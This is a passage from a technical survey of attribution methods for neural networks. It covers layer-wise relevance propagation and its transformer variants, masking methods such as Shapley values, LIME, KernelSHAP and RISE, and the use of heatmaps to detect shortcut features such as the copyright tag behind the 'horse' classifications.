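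In a ReLU network without constant terms, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that each unit k in some layer has relevance h_k × g_k, where h_k is its output and g_k is the gradient of the score with respect to that output. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the score and the gradient is 1. An active unit's output is the sum of its contributions, so h_k cancels against the denominator, and input j gets x_j × w_jk × g_k from unit k. Summing over all k gives x_j times the gradient of the score with respect to x_j, so the same argument applies one layer down. In the example, multiplying the gradient (1, −1) by the input (3, 2) gives (3, −2). If the units do have constants, the two results still match as long as each constant keeps its own share of the relevance, but the inputs' attributions then no longer add up to the score.

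So the basic rule has all the faults of gradient times input, including the noise. The other rules are meant to avoid these faults. Suppose b rises to 2.9, so that the unit's output is only 0.1. The basic rule gives (3, −2.9), two large attributions for a unit that contributes almost nothing. With ε = 0.25, the epsilon rule gives about (0.86, −0.83). It absorbs relevance where contributions nearly cancel, so the map no longer adds up to the full score.

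Samek and colleagues defend the positive-only rule by arguing that in a stack of convolutional layers it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel had a positive or negative effect, so it is more practical to give credit to a whole group of pixels. They concede that the rule's maps are not selective enough on typical image classifiers. The gamma rule is a compromise between the basic and positive-only rules, and approaches the latter as γ grows.

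A full backward pass usually combines several rules. For example, to explain why a network recognised a rooster, Samek and colleagues use the epsilon rule for the last two layers and the positive-only rule below them. Pooling layers that keep only the largest of several values pass all the relevance to that value. The first layer may need its own rule, because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing.

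LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and a graphics processor can produce hundreds of maps per second. The choice of rules is LRP's weak point. Samek and colleagues suggest trying several combinations and keeping the one that does best on an objective measure of quality. Without such a measure, users may be tempted to keep the combination whose maps look best, though a map's appearance is little evidence of how the network works.

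### What changes in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain two kinds of operation for which the LRP formula has no answer. The first is attention. At each position j, an attention layer computes

O_j = Σ_i A_ji × V_i

where V_i is the information available from position i, called its value, and A_ji is the attention weight that j gives to i. This looks like an ordinary weighted sum, but the weights themselves depend on the input. They come from comparing a "query" at j with a "key" at i and turning the results into proportions with a softmax. So how much of the relevance belongs to the value, and how much to the weight?

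The same question arose with LSTMs, older language networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They multiply signals by gates that let information through or hold it back. Samek and colleagues report that, on standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal clearly beat splitting it equally between signal and gate.

For transformers, Ali and colleagues chose a similar solution in 2022 with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all relevance to the values. Achtibat and colleagues objected that this ignores how the network computes those weights, and in 2024 they introduced AttnLRP, which gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax with a linear approximation, then splits the result equally between queries and keys.

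AttnLRP has become the usual starting point. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies its rules to models that handle images and text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient version that computes gradient times input, with altered backward rules in the attention and normalisation layers.

The more elaborate treatment of attention helps on some tests but not others. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on BERT, a transformer. The researchers trained it to classify film reviews, removed one word at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and correlated these changes with each method's attributions. On short review sentences the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews the two were nearly equal,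 at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients did much worse, at −0.05 on the short sentences and 0.00 on the long reviews. The difference between the LRP methods came mostly from the middle and later layers.

You et al. attribute the problem to AttnLRP's softmax rule. When attention is spread evenly because no word stands out, AttnLRP still spreads relevance over all the words. Attention also looks even when several words match strongly and about equally, and the rule's linear approximation then misses how much would change if one of them were removed.

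But removing single words is only one way to measure importance. In a review that contains "excellent" twice, removing either one may change little, although both contributed. You and colleagues also ran a test that removes many words in order of their attribution, comparing the effect of starting with the least relevant words and with the most relevant. AttnLRP was slightly ahead on short sentences (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP on long reviews (6.75 against 6.36). These differences are too small to pick a winner, and BERT is small and old by current standards.

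Normalisation is the second problem. Transformers repeatedly rescale the values at each position to a standard size. A simplified version divides two values by their joint length, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If the score is the first result, 0.6, gradient times input gives 0.384 to the first value and −0.384 to the second, which add up to 0 instead of 0.6. The total is 0 for any input, because scaling both values by the same positive factor doesn't change the result. Relevance would therefore disappear at every normalisation layer. A common fix is to treat the length as a constant, which gives 0.6 to the first value and 0 to the second, so the total equals the score.

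That solution does not account for the fact that the second value reduces the first result. Before transformers existed, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) faced the same choice in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, which deals with image networks where strong neighbours suppress a unit. They compared passing relevance straight through with a rule that gives neighbours relevance of the opposite sign for suppressing the unit. To test the rules, they replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the falling score, so lower numbers are better. On 5,000 small photographs, the new rule reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 when combined with the epsilon rule. On a larger image collection, it helped a lot with ε = 1 but was slightly worse with the positive-only rule, so a normalisation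 rule has to be judged together with the rules around it.

New network designs keep introducing new kinds of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) calls writing a rule for each one unsustainable, and proposes rules for the elementary operations from which all layers are built. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) says that explanations of transformers are missing positional attribution.

### A comparison on vision-language models

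Vision-language models take a picture and a question and write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on such models, including their own, VTRACE. The input parts are tokens, here image patches and pieces of words.

Their main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on six collections of visual questions. The model answered each question once, and every method had to explain the same complete response. Yuan and colleagues then removed input tokens in up to 20 steps, from the highest attribution to the lowest, by blurring image patches and replacing words with padding. After each step they measured how likely the model still was to produce its original response. In this deletion test a good map makes the likelihood fall quickly, so a low value is better. The insertion test starts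 from the fully degraded input and restores the tokens in the same order, so a high value is better. These are the results on MMStar, a collection of questions chosen because they require looking at the picture:

| Method | How it works | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Replaces words and observes the effect | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |
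| HETA | Adds second derivatives to gradients | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.245 |
| FlowTracer | Treats attention as a flow network | 0.532 | 0.412 | 0.506 | 0.226 |
| IFR | Splits each layer's output among tokens | 0.539 | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| Attention Rollout | Multiplies attention weights across layers | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | Propagates relevance | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
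| FlashTrace | Follows attributions through a few reasoning steps | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | Adds up all paths through the reasoning | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

VTRACE also performed best on the other five collections. Compared with the best competitor on each, it improved insertion by an average of 6.8% and reduced deletion by 9.3% for images alone. For images and text together, it improved insertion by 7.1% and reduced deletion by 18.0%. AttnLRP was the strongest of the seven existing methods on MMStar and VisualPuzzles when only image patches counted. On MathVerse, a collection of mathematical problems with diagrams, four of the others had better insertion scores than AttnLRP.

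VTRACE seems to lead because it follows indirect influence. An image patch may lead the model to write "badge", which then leads it to the answer. In one example, the decisive clue was a police officer's cap. It ranked 164th among 176 image patches when Yuan and colleagues counted only direct influence on the answer, 51st when they followed the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all paths. Without this step, VTRACE's average insertion score for images and text fell from 0.610 to 0.470.

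The combined ranking slightly favors VTRACE, because VTRACE adjusts the balance between image and text by masking each of them and measuring the likelihood of the response, which is very close to what the test measures. Without this adjustment, its average insertion score is still 0.602, and the image-only results don't change. The comparison also leaves out plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so it doesn't show how they would perform on these models.

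AttnLRP takes a lot of compute and memory on long responses. It needs a separate backward pass for every output token it explains, and at around 3,000 tokens it used 87 GB of memory, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE.

### Should equivalent networks get the same map?

The positive-only rule can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. For inputs of zero or more, min(x, 1) equals both 1 − max(0, 1 − x) and max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). At x = 2, the first version is 1 − 0. Its only positive contribution is the constant, so the rule gives x an attribution of 0. The second version is 2 − 1. Its positive contribution comes from a unit that depends on x, so the rule gives x an attribution of 1.

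Attention has the same problem. You et al. illustrate it with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If relevance is split equally at every multiplication, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of (6, 6, 12), while starting with the last two gives (12, 6, 6). Yet setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the product by 24.

A method satisfies implementation invariance if its maps depend only on the function, not on how it is computed. Gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps, and so do methods built from gradients, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods that don't.

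*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats this as a defect, because attributing an output means assigning credit for it to the inputs, and that definition doesn't depend on how the network is built. Training from different random starting points can also produce different weights for the same function, and a user would then see different maps for no good reason.

The most damaging example is in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). The paper starts with an image network in which some regions of the picture are disconnected from the score. It then adds units that collect signals from those regions but cancel each other out, so the output stays the same. After this change, the positive-only rule assigned nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions.

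Defenders of LRP answer that the network's inner structure is worth using. Samek and colleagues argue that the function a deep network computes is too irregular to explain in one step, but each layer is simple. Working layer by layer avoids shattered gradients and needs no sampling. They accept that the method then depends on how the network is built, which is sometimes what the user wants. For example, they say the positive-only rule works very well for deciding which parts of an image network to prune, and for that purpose two networks with the same outputs but different units should get different explanations.

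For an input heatmap, the critics have the stronger argument. If a region cannot affect the score, a map that colours it is wrong, whatever the network computes internally. But that network was built deliberately, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. In a milder example, You et al. built two simplified attention networks with the same trained weights but different orders of multiplication. On images of handwritten digits, the AttnLRP maps of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79.

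Implementation invariance also doesn't guarantee a good map, since a method that produced the same map for every network would satisfy it. In the same experiment, the maps from Integrated Gradients were identical for both networks, as invariance requires, but their correlation with the effect of removing single pixels was −0.37. The correlation for AttnLRP's maps was close to zero.

Converting a network to a standard form before applying LRP is a practical solution to part of the problem. Users of image networks already do this when they merge a batch normalisation layer, which rescales values by fixed numbers once training is done, into the layer next to it. You et al. suggest treating whole attention blocks in a similar way but have not worked out a method.

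## Computing a map by masking the input

Masking uses only a system's outputs, so it works without the access to inner workings that gradients and relevance propagation need. It can be applied, for example, to a commercial classifier behind a web interface or an old program whose source code is lost. Masking methods replace some parts of the input with reference content, run the system again and record the score. They differ in which parts they remove together and in how they turn the recorded scores into a map.

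### One part at a time

The simplest method masks each part in turn and assigns it the resulting fall in the score:

R_i = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

For n parts this takes n + 1 queries. With photographs, people commonly slide a square across the image, as Zeiler and Fergus did, because masking a single pixel rarely changes the classifier's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64 by 64 pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, that square has 21 positions in each direction, so one map takes 441 masked copies.

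This method fails when two parts of the input provide the same evidence. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering either one leaves the other in view, and the score for "dog" may hardly change. Both dogs then get an attribution near zero.

Two small functions show the problem exactly. OR returns 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and AND returns 1 only if both are. Let both inputs be 1, with a reference of 0:

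| Inputs left in place | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For OR, removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so the map is (0, 0), the same as for a system that ignores both inputs. For AND, removing either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so the map is (1, 1), and the attributions add up to twice the difference in scores, as they did for the earlier product ab.

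### Shapley values

A part's Shapley value is its effect averaged over all orders of adding the parts, so it also includes the part's effect when others are missing. For OR, the first input added gets 1 and the second gets 0, while for AND the second gets the 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets ½ in both cases.

For n parts the formula is

R_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

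Here v(S) is the score when only the parts in S remain, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out part i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the members of S come before i. Computing v(S) requires deciding what "absent" means, which is discussed in the section "Choosing the score, the input parts and the reference".

AND and OR get the same map because of two properties that most people want a map to have. Completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 1, and equal treatment of interchangeable inputs requires them to be the same. Any method with both properties must give (½, ½) for both functions, so one number per part cannot distinguish AND from OR. Suppose a map of a lender's decision gives equal credit to an applicant's income and savings. The map doesn't show whether the system requires both or accepts either one, so it doesn't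 show whether the applicant could lose their job and still get the loan. Removing one part at a time distinguishes AND from OR, but it cannot distinguish OR from a system that ignores its inputs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defend Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. It covers methods that describe the score as a base value plus one number for each part that is present. Among these, only Shapley values reproduce the actual score, give nothing to missing parts and satisfy a condition called consistency. Consistency means that if a system changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, the part's attribution does not fall. The theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values once someone has decided how to remove parts, but it doesn't help with that decision.

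The main obstacle is the number of queries, because n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. At 100 queries per second, the roughly one million combinations of 20 parts would take almost three hours, and 30 parts would take about four months. Exact values take much less computation for decision trees ("Maps for trees, kernel machines, nearest neighbours and clusters"). For most other systems, people use estimates.

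The most direct estimation method draws some orders at random. For each order, it starts from the reference, adds the parts in that order, and records each change in the score. It then averages the changes for each part. With 20 parts, a hundred orders take about 2,000 queries instead of a million. The changes within each order add up to the full difference in scores, so the averages do too.

### LIME

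LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple formula to a system's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as superpixels for a photograph or words for a text.
2. Make many copies with random parts missing. In a photograph, the missing superpixels become grey.
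3. Run the system on every copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses.
5. Fit a weighted linear formula that predicts the score from which parts are present, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the attributions.

With 5,000 copies, explaining one decision of a classifier that combines 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining how Inception, a large image network of the time, classified a photograph took about 10 minutes. "Making maps for audio classifiers" covers two versions for sound, SoundLIME and audioLIME.

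Ribeiro and colleagues explained a support vector machine that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one decision depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the accuracy was a poor guide to how the classifier would do on other texts.

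The width σ in step 4 strongly affects the result. Suppose we fit LIME to all four input combinations of OR and AND, and each missing input halves a copy's weight. The coefficients are then (⅓, ⅓) for OR and (⅔, ⅔) for AND. These lack completeness, since they sum to ⅔ and 4/3 instead of 1. If all copies have equal weight, both functions get (½, ½). With a very narrow width, the coefficients approach the one-at-a-time results, (0, 0) for OR and (1, 1) for AND. A reader therefore needs to know the width to interpret the coefficients. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also reports that the weighting strongly affects how non-linear effects are divided among the parts.

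Ribeiro and colleagues describe two further limits. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain why, because the tint is everywhere. If the score changes irregularly even close to the input, no linear formula will fit it. LIME can measure the second problem by comparing the formula's predictions with the recorded scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the result, which seems a minimum requirement for any LIME map.

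### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found weights for which a linear fit like LIME's returns Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a copy with k of its n parts present the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. With four parts, a copy with one or three parts present has a weight of ¼, and a copy with two has ⅛. Copies that are nearly empty therefore count as much as copies that are nearly complete, whereas LIME favours the nearly complete ones. The weight is infinite when all parts or no parts are present, which forces the formula to match those two scores exactly and so guarantees completeness.

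Fitting all 2ⁿ combinations would save nothing, so KernelSHAP draws a random sample of them. The *shapr* software package always includes the full and empty combinations (*shapr*, 2025). *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) says the method is efficient because each query helps to estimate every part's value at once. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* compared this kind of regression with sampling orders on two decision trees, one that used 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. Regression was much more accurate on both, though sampling orders worked well for small or nearly linear models. The regression included a penalty that favours formulas with few parts, which probably helped with the second tree.

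### Sampling error

Two runs of a sampling method on the same input give different maps because they draw different combinations. For OR, apart from the full and empty combinations, KernelSHAP can draw only "a alone" and "b alone", and both have a score of 1. The fitted value for a is the share of draws that were "a alone". If that is 6 draws out of 10, the map is (0.6, 0.4) instead of (½, ½). The standard deviation of the value for a is about 0.16 with 10 draws and 0.016 with 1,000.

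Covert and Lee (2020) proved in *Improving KernelSHAP* that, for a modified version of KernelSHAP, the variance of this error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many queries. The original is harder to analyse, so they ran it 250 times on one prediction from census data about income. Almost all of its error was random scatter rather than bias, and its estimates scattered less than the modified version's. They also recommend pairing every sampled combination with the one that contains exactly the parts it leaves out. In the OR example, "a alone" would always come with "b alone", and a single pair would give the exact answer.

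The error is mostly random, so repeated runs show how large it is. The map can be computed perhaps ten times with different random seeds, and the mean and standard deviation taken for each part. If two regions differ by less than the maps vary between runs, their order is meaningless, and more queries are needed. A small spread does not make a map correct, because every run uses the same reference and the same division into parts.

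### RISE

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, dispenses with the linear fit. It shows the system thousands of randomly masked copies and averages the masks, giving more weight to those with higher scores:

R_i = [1 / (N × p)] × Σ score of copy m × visibility of i in copy m

N is the number of copies and p is the average visibility of a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues start each mask as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each visible with a probability of ½. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, shift it by a random amount, and black out the hidden areas. They use a coarse grid because masking each pixel independently would create far more possible masks, and because small scattered changes can alter a network's score erratically. Even the coarse grid has about 560 trillion patterns, of which they sampled 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.

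In one photograph, a network detected a cow in a flock of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep.

If we ignore the masks' smooth edges, the number RISE gives a pixel is the average score of the copies in which that pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't get zero. For example, if a score equals a and ignores b, and both inputs are 1 and each is visible half the time, RISE gives 1 to a and ½ to b. Only differences within a RISE map are informative, so a colour scale that starts at zero would wrongly suggest that b matters.

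Petsiuk and colleagues compared methods by deletion and insertion on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the network for which RISE used 8,000 masks, it scored 0.108 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the sliding square. RISE also scored best on insertion. But it used eight times as many samples as LIME, and the deletion test blacked out pixels much as RISE does. The results show that RISE can compete with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, but not that its averaging beats LIME's linear fit for the same number of queries.

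### Learned masks

One can search for a good mask instead of trying random ones. Each pixel gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends the photograph with the reference. An optimiser adjusts these values to lower the score as much as possible while hiding as little as possible. Fong and Vedaldi took this approach in 2017. Such methods usually adjust the mask by backpropagation through the system, so being able to query the system is not enough.

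The result depends on the goal of the search. The smallest mask that destroys the score covers both inputs of an OR but only one of an AND. The smallest region that preserves the score contains one input for an OR and both for an AND. Running both searches would distinguish the two functions, but whenever one input is enough, the choice between a and b is arbitrary.

A separate search for every photograph is slow. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network, the explainer, to produce the map in one pass. During training, their method, AHA, averages the explainer's map within each cell of a grid and ranks the cells. It then removes cells from the photograph in that order, or adds them to a blank one, and records the classifier's score. Training adjusts the explainer so that the score falls quickly as cells are removed and rises quickly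 as they are added. A strict ranking changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking, in which a cell can be partly first and partly second.

They tested it on a vision transformer with 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
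| TIS, which removes groups of patches | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| MDA, which optimises the order for each photograph | 0.16 | 0.61 | 13.6 |
| AHA | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra training steps per photograph | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Training the explainer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Including training, AHA takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 maps and less than TIS after about 14,000. Each new classifier needs a new explainer, and training one requires gradients through the classifier.

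AHA has an advantage in this table because its training optimised the same two measures. On other tests its lead is smaller or disappears. On ROAD, which fills removed regions with noisy estimates from their surroundings, AHA scored 0.555 and TIS 0.543. On MAS, which also accounts for the size of the attributions, MDA led AHA by 0.497 to 0.471.

A more serious problem is that the explainer doesn't run the classifier when it draws a map. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, then used an explainer trained on the original classifier. The explainer's map still marked the usual features of sunglasses. The map moved to the circle only after extra training steps on the photograph, which do run the new classifier. Without those steps, a trained explainer predicts what a map would probably look like, and it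 is least reliable when a classifier behaves unexpectedly.

### Maps of pairs and sets

To separate AND from OR, a map needs a number for the pair as well as for each part. The usual measure is

I(a, b) = v(both) − v(only a) − v(only b) + v(neither)

This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. A positive value means that the parts need each other, a negative value means that they duplicate each other, and a sum such as a + b gives 0. It also explains why the Shapley values were equal. Each input gets its effect on its own plus half of the interaction, which is 0 + ½ for AND and 1 − ½ for OR. ("Maps for programs, simulators and human observers" takes up exclusive-or, a harder case.)

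The same idea extends to larger sets, where it is called the Harsanyi dividend. The dividend of a set T is the sum of v(S) over all subsets S of T, with a minus sign when the number of parts in T but not in S is odd. A set of k parts therefore needs 2ᵏ queries. Even pairs soon become too numerous. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by looking for a few large sets. The method divides the photograph into regions with a segmentation network and, within a region, starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution. It then adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel is large, meaning that changing one pixel alters the effect of changing the other. The search continues from the added pixels, with a limit of 2,000 pixels per set. After finding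 five sets, H-Sets scores each one by averaging gradients between the reference and the photograph for random subsets of its pixels.

On ImageNet, H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per photograph, depending on the network, compared with at most 0.25 seconds for Integrated Gradients. Its maps did better on ROAD for all four networks. On VGG16, for example, they scored 0.34, against 0.13 for Integrated Gradients and 0.32 for MoXI, an interaction method that inserts and deletes patches. Since MoXI's score was so close, the gain over Integrated Gradients may come largely from highlighting compact regions.

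These maps still do not distinguish pixels that must occur together (AND) from pixels that duplicate each other (OR). H-Sets uses the absolute values of the gradients, so its scores are never negative and cannot separate the two cases. It also merges the five sets into one picture, which again leaves one number per pixel and hides which pixels belong together. Interactions can be shown separately for a few parts, but 20 parts have 190 pairs, too many to draw legibly over a photograph. H-Sets also requires second derivatives, so it cannot be used on systems that can only be queried.

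### Unfamiliar inputs

Masking by queries works on any system that accepts modified inputs, but many of those inputs are unlike anything the system was built for. Sarpong and Commey list such inputs among the common causes of misleading attributions. Removing one part leaves most of a photograph intact, RISE hides about half of it, and KernelSHAP sometimes hides nearly all of it. With 20 parts, about 15% of the combinations KernelSHAP samples contain only one part, which could be a single superpixel on a grey background.

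A mask can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. A high score for "balloon" would then come from the mask's outline, but the map would attribute it to whatever was inside the mask. Blurring avoids sharp outlines but removes less information. They found that blurring small regions was of little use for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from what remains visible through the blur.

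## Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but has nothing to do with the intended task. Test accuracy can't reveal a shortcut that the test images also contain, because the classifier uses it to label those images correctly. Image heatmaps are best known for finding such shortcuts. The standard example is a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag.

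### The horse classifier

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with objects from 20 classes. One was a deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on a later edition of PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, which is not a neural network. It works in four steps:

1. Describe thousands of small, overlapping patches of the photograph by the directions of the edges in them.
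2. Compare each patch with 256 prototypes, which are typical kinds of patch learned from the training photographs.
3. Record how the patches deviate from each prototype on average. The resulting list of numbers is the Fisher vector. The classifier computes one for the whole photograph and one for each of seven sub-areas, such as its quarters.
4. Multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. A linear support vector machine for each class supplies the weights.

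To get a heatmap, Bach and colleagues carried layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) backwards through these steps:

R_d = w_d × φ_d + b/D

R_l = Σ_d R_d × m_d(l) / Σ_l′ m_d(l′)

R_p = Σ_l R_l / (number of pixels in patch l)

The first formula assigns entry d of the Fisher vector its own term in the score plus an equal share of the constant b. Here φ_d is the entry's value after rescaling and w_d is its weight. The second formula divides the entry's relevance among the patches in proportion to m_d(l), the amount that patch l contributed to the entry. The third spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, and a pixel's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the patches that cover it. This even spreading makes the maps coarser than those of the deep network.

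Patches can push an entry up or down, so the denominator in the second formula can be close to zero. Bach and colleagues therefore added a stabilising constant, as in the epsilon rule. To test the maps, they replaced patch descriptions with random ones. The score fell faster when they started with the most relevant patches than when they replaced them in random order.

They measured accuracy by average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph that contains the object above every photograph that doesn't. These are the results for three classes and the mean over all 20:

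| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network | Marked in the Fisher-vector maps | Marked in the deep network's maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool and grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water | Boat |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag | Horse and rider |
| All 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% | | |

The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses. But in the Fisher-vector map of one horse photograph, nearly all the relevance was in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The average map over many horse photographs was also bright in that corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags. The paper's title, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing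 What Machines Really Learn*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

A bright corner in the heatmap only suggests that the classifier depends on the tag. To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

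These edits are convincing, but they cover only a few pictures, and a green meadow may already have made the car picture a little like a horse picture. Across the whole test set, the Fisher-vector classifier found a much larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it, while the deep network showed almost no such difference. The tag can't explain all of the 80.5%, since four fifths of the horse photographs lack it. Many of those come from riding competitions, and in these the Fisher-vector maps often mark the hurdles.

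The Fisher-vector classifier also relies on a shortcut for boats, in this case water rather than a tag. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and classified the image as "aeroplane". Water is a reasonable clue on this benchmark, but a classifier that depends on it will fail on boats in dry dock.

### Looking at many maps at once

The deep network had a shortcut of its own, although Bach and colleagues had concluded that it based its decisions on the objects and ignored their surroundings. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. A faintly coloured border in one map looks suspicious only when it recurs in dozens of others, and nobody can keep thousands of maps in mind to notice the pattern.

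Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink all maps to the same size, here a grid of 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the attributions in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Calculate from the links how many separate groups the maps form, and assign each map to a group.
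5. Inspect examples from each group, especially small groups that stand apart.

Step 4 uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Suppose there are four maps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros is the number of unconnected groups. Adding a link a tenth as strong between the two pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. Two values are still near zero, followed by a jump to 2. Real maps rarely form completely separate groups, so SpRAy looks for this jump, called the eigengap.

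SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs. The heatmaps in one group marked a horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two groups marked the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag, because it covers few pixels and photographs group by colour and composition. The tag stands out in a heatmap because the heatmap leaves out most of what the classifier doesn't use.

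The deep network's shortcut appeared in the class "aeroplane". The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded wide photographs at the top and bottom by repeating the outermost pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this padding produces smooth blue bands. One group of heatmaps marked these bands instead of the aircraft.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed the padding. Replacing the repeated pixels with random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, while replacing them with a uniform sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, a band of a suitable uniform colour raised the score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. This check is stronger than the one for the horses because it covers the whole test set and shows that the relevant property of the border is its lack of structure.

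A person still has to decide whether a group found by SpRAy is suspicious. SpRAy also compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when the shortcut is always in the same place. That is probably why the maps showing the tag formed two groups, and a tag at random positions might form none. If every photograph of a class contained the shortcut, the maps might all fall into one group, so none would stand out.

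*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanations based on LRP and reports that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels. Many later systems build on such models and can inherit their shortcuts.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Success stories like the horse tag don't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut. To find out, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

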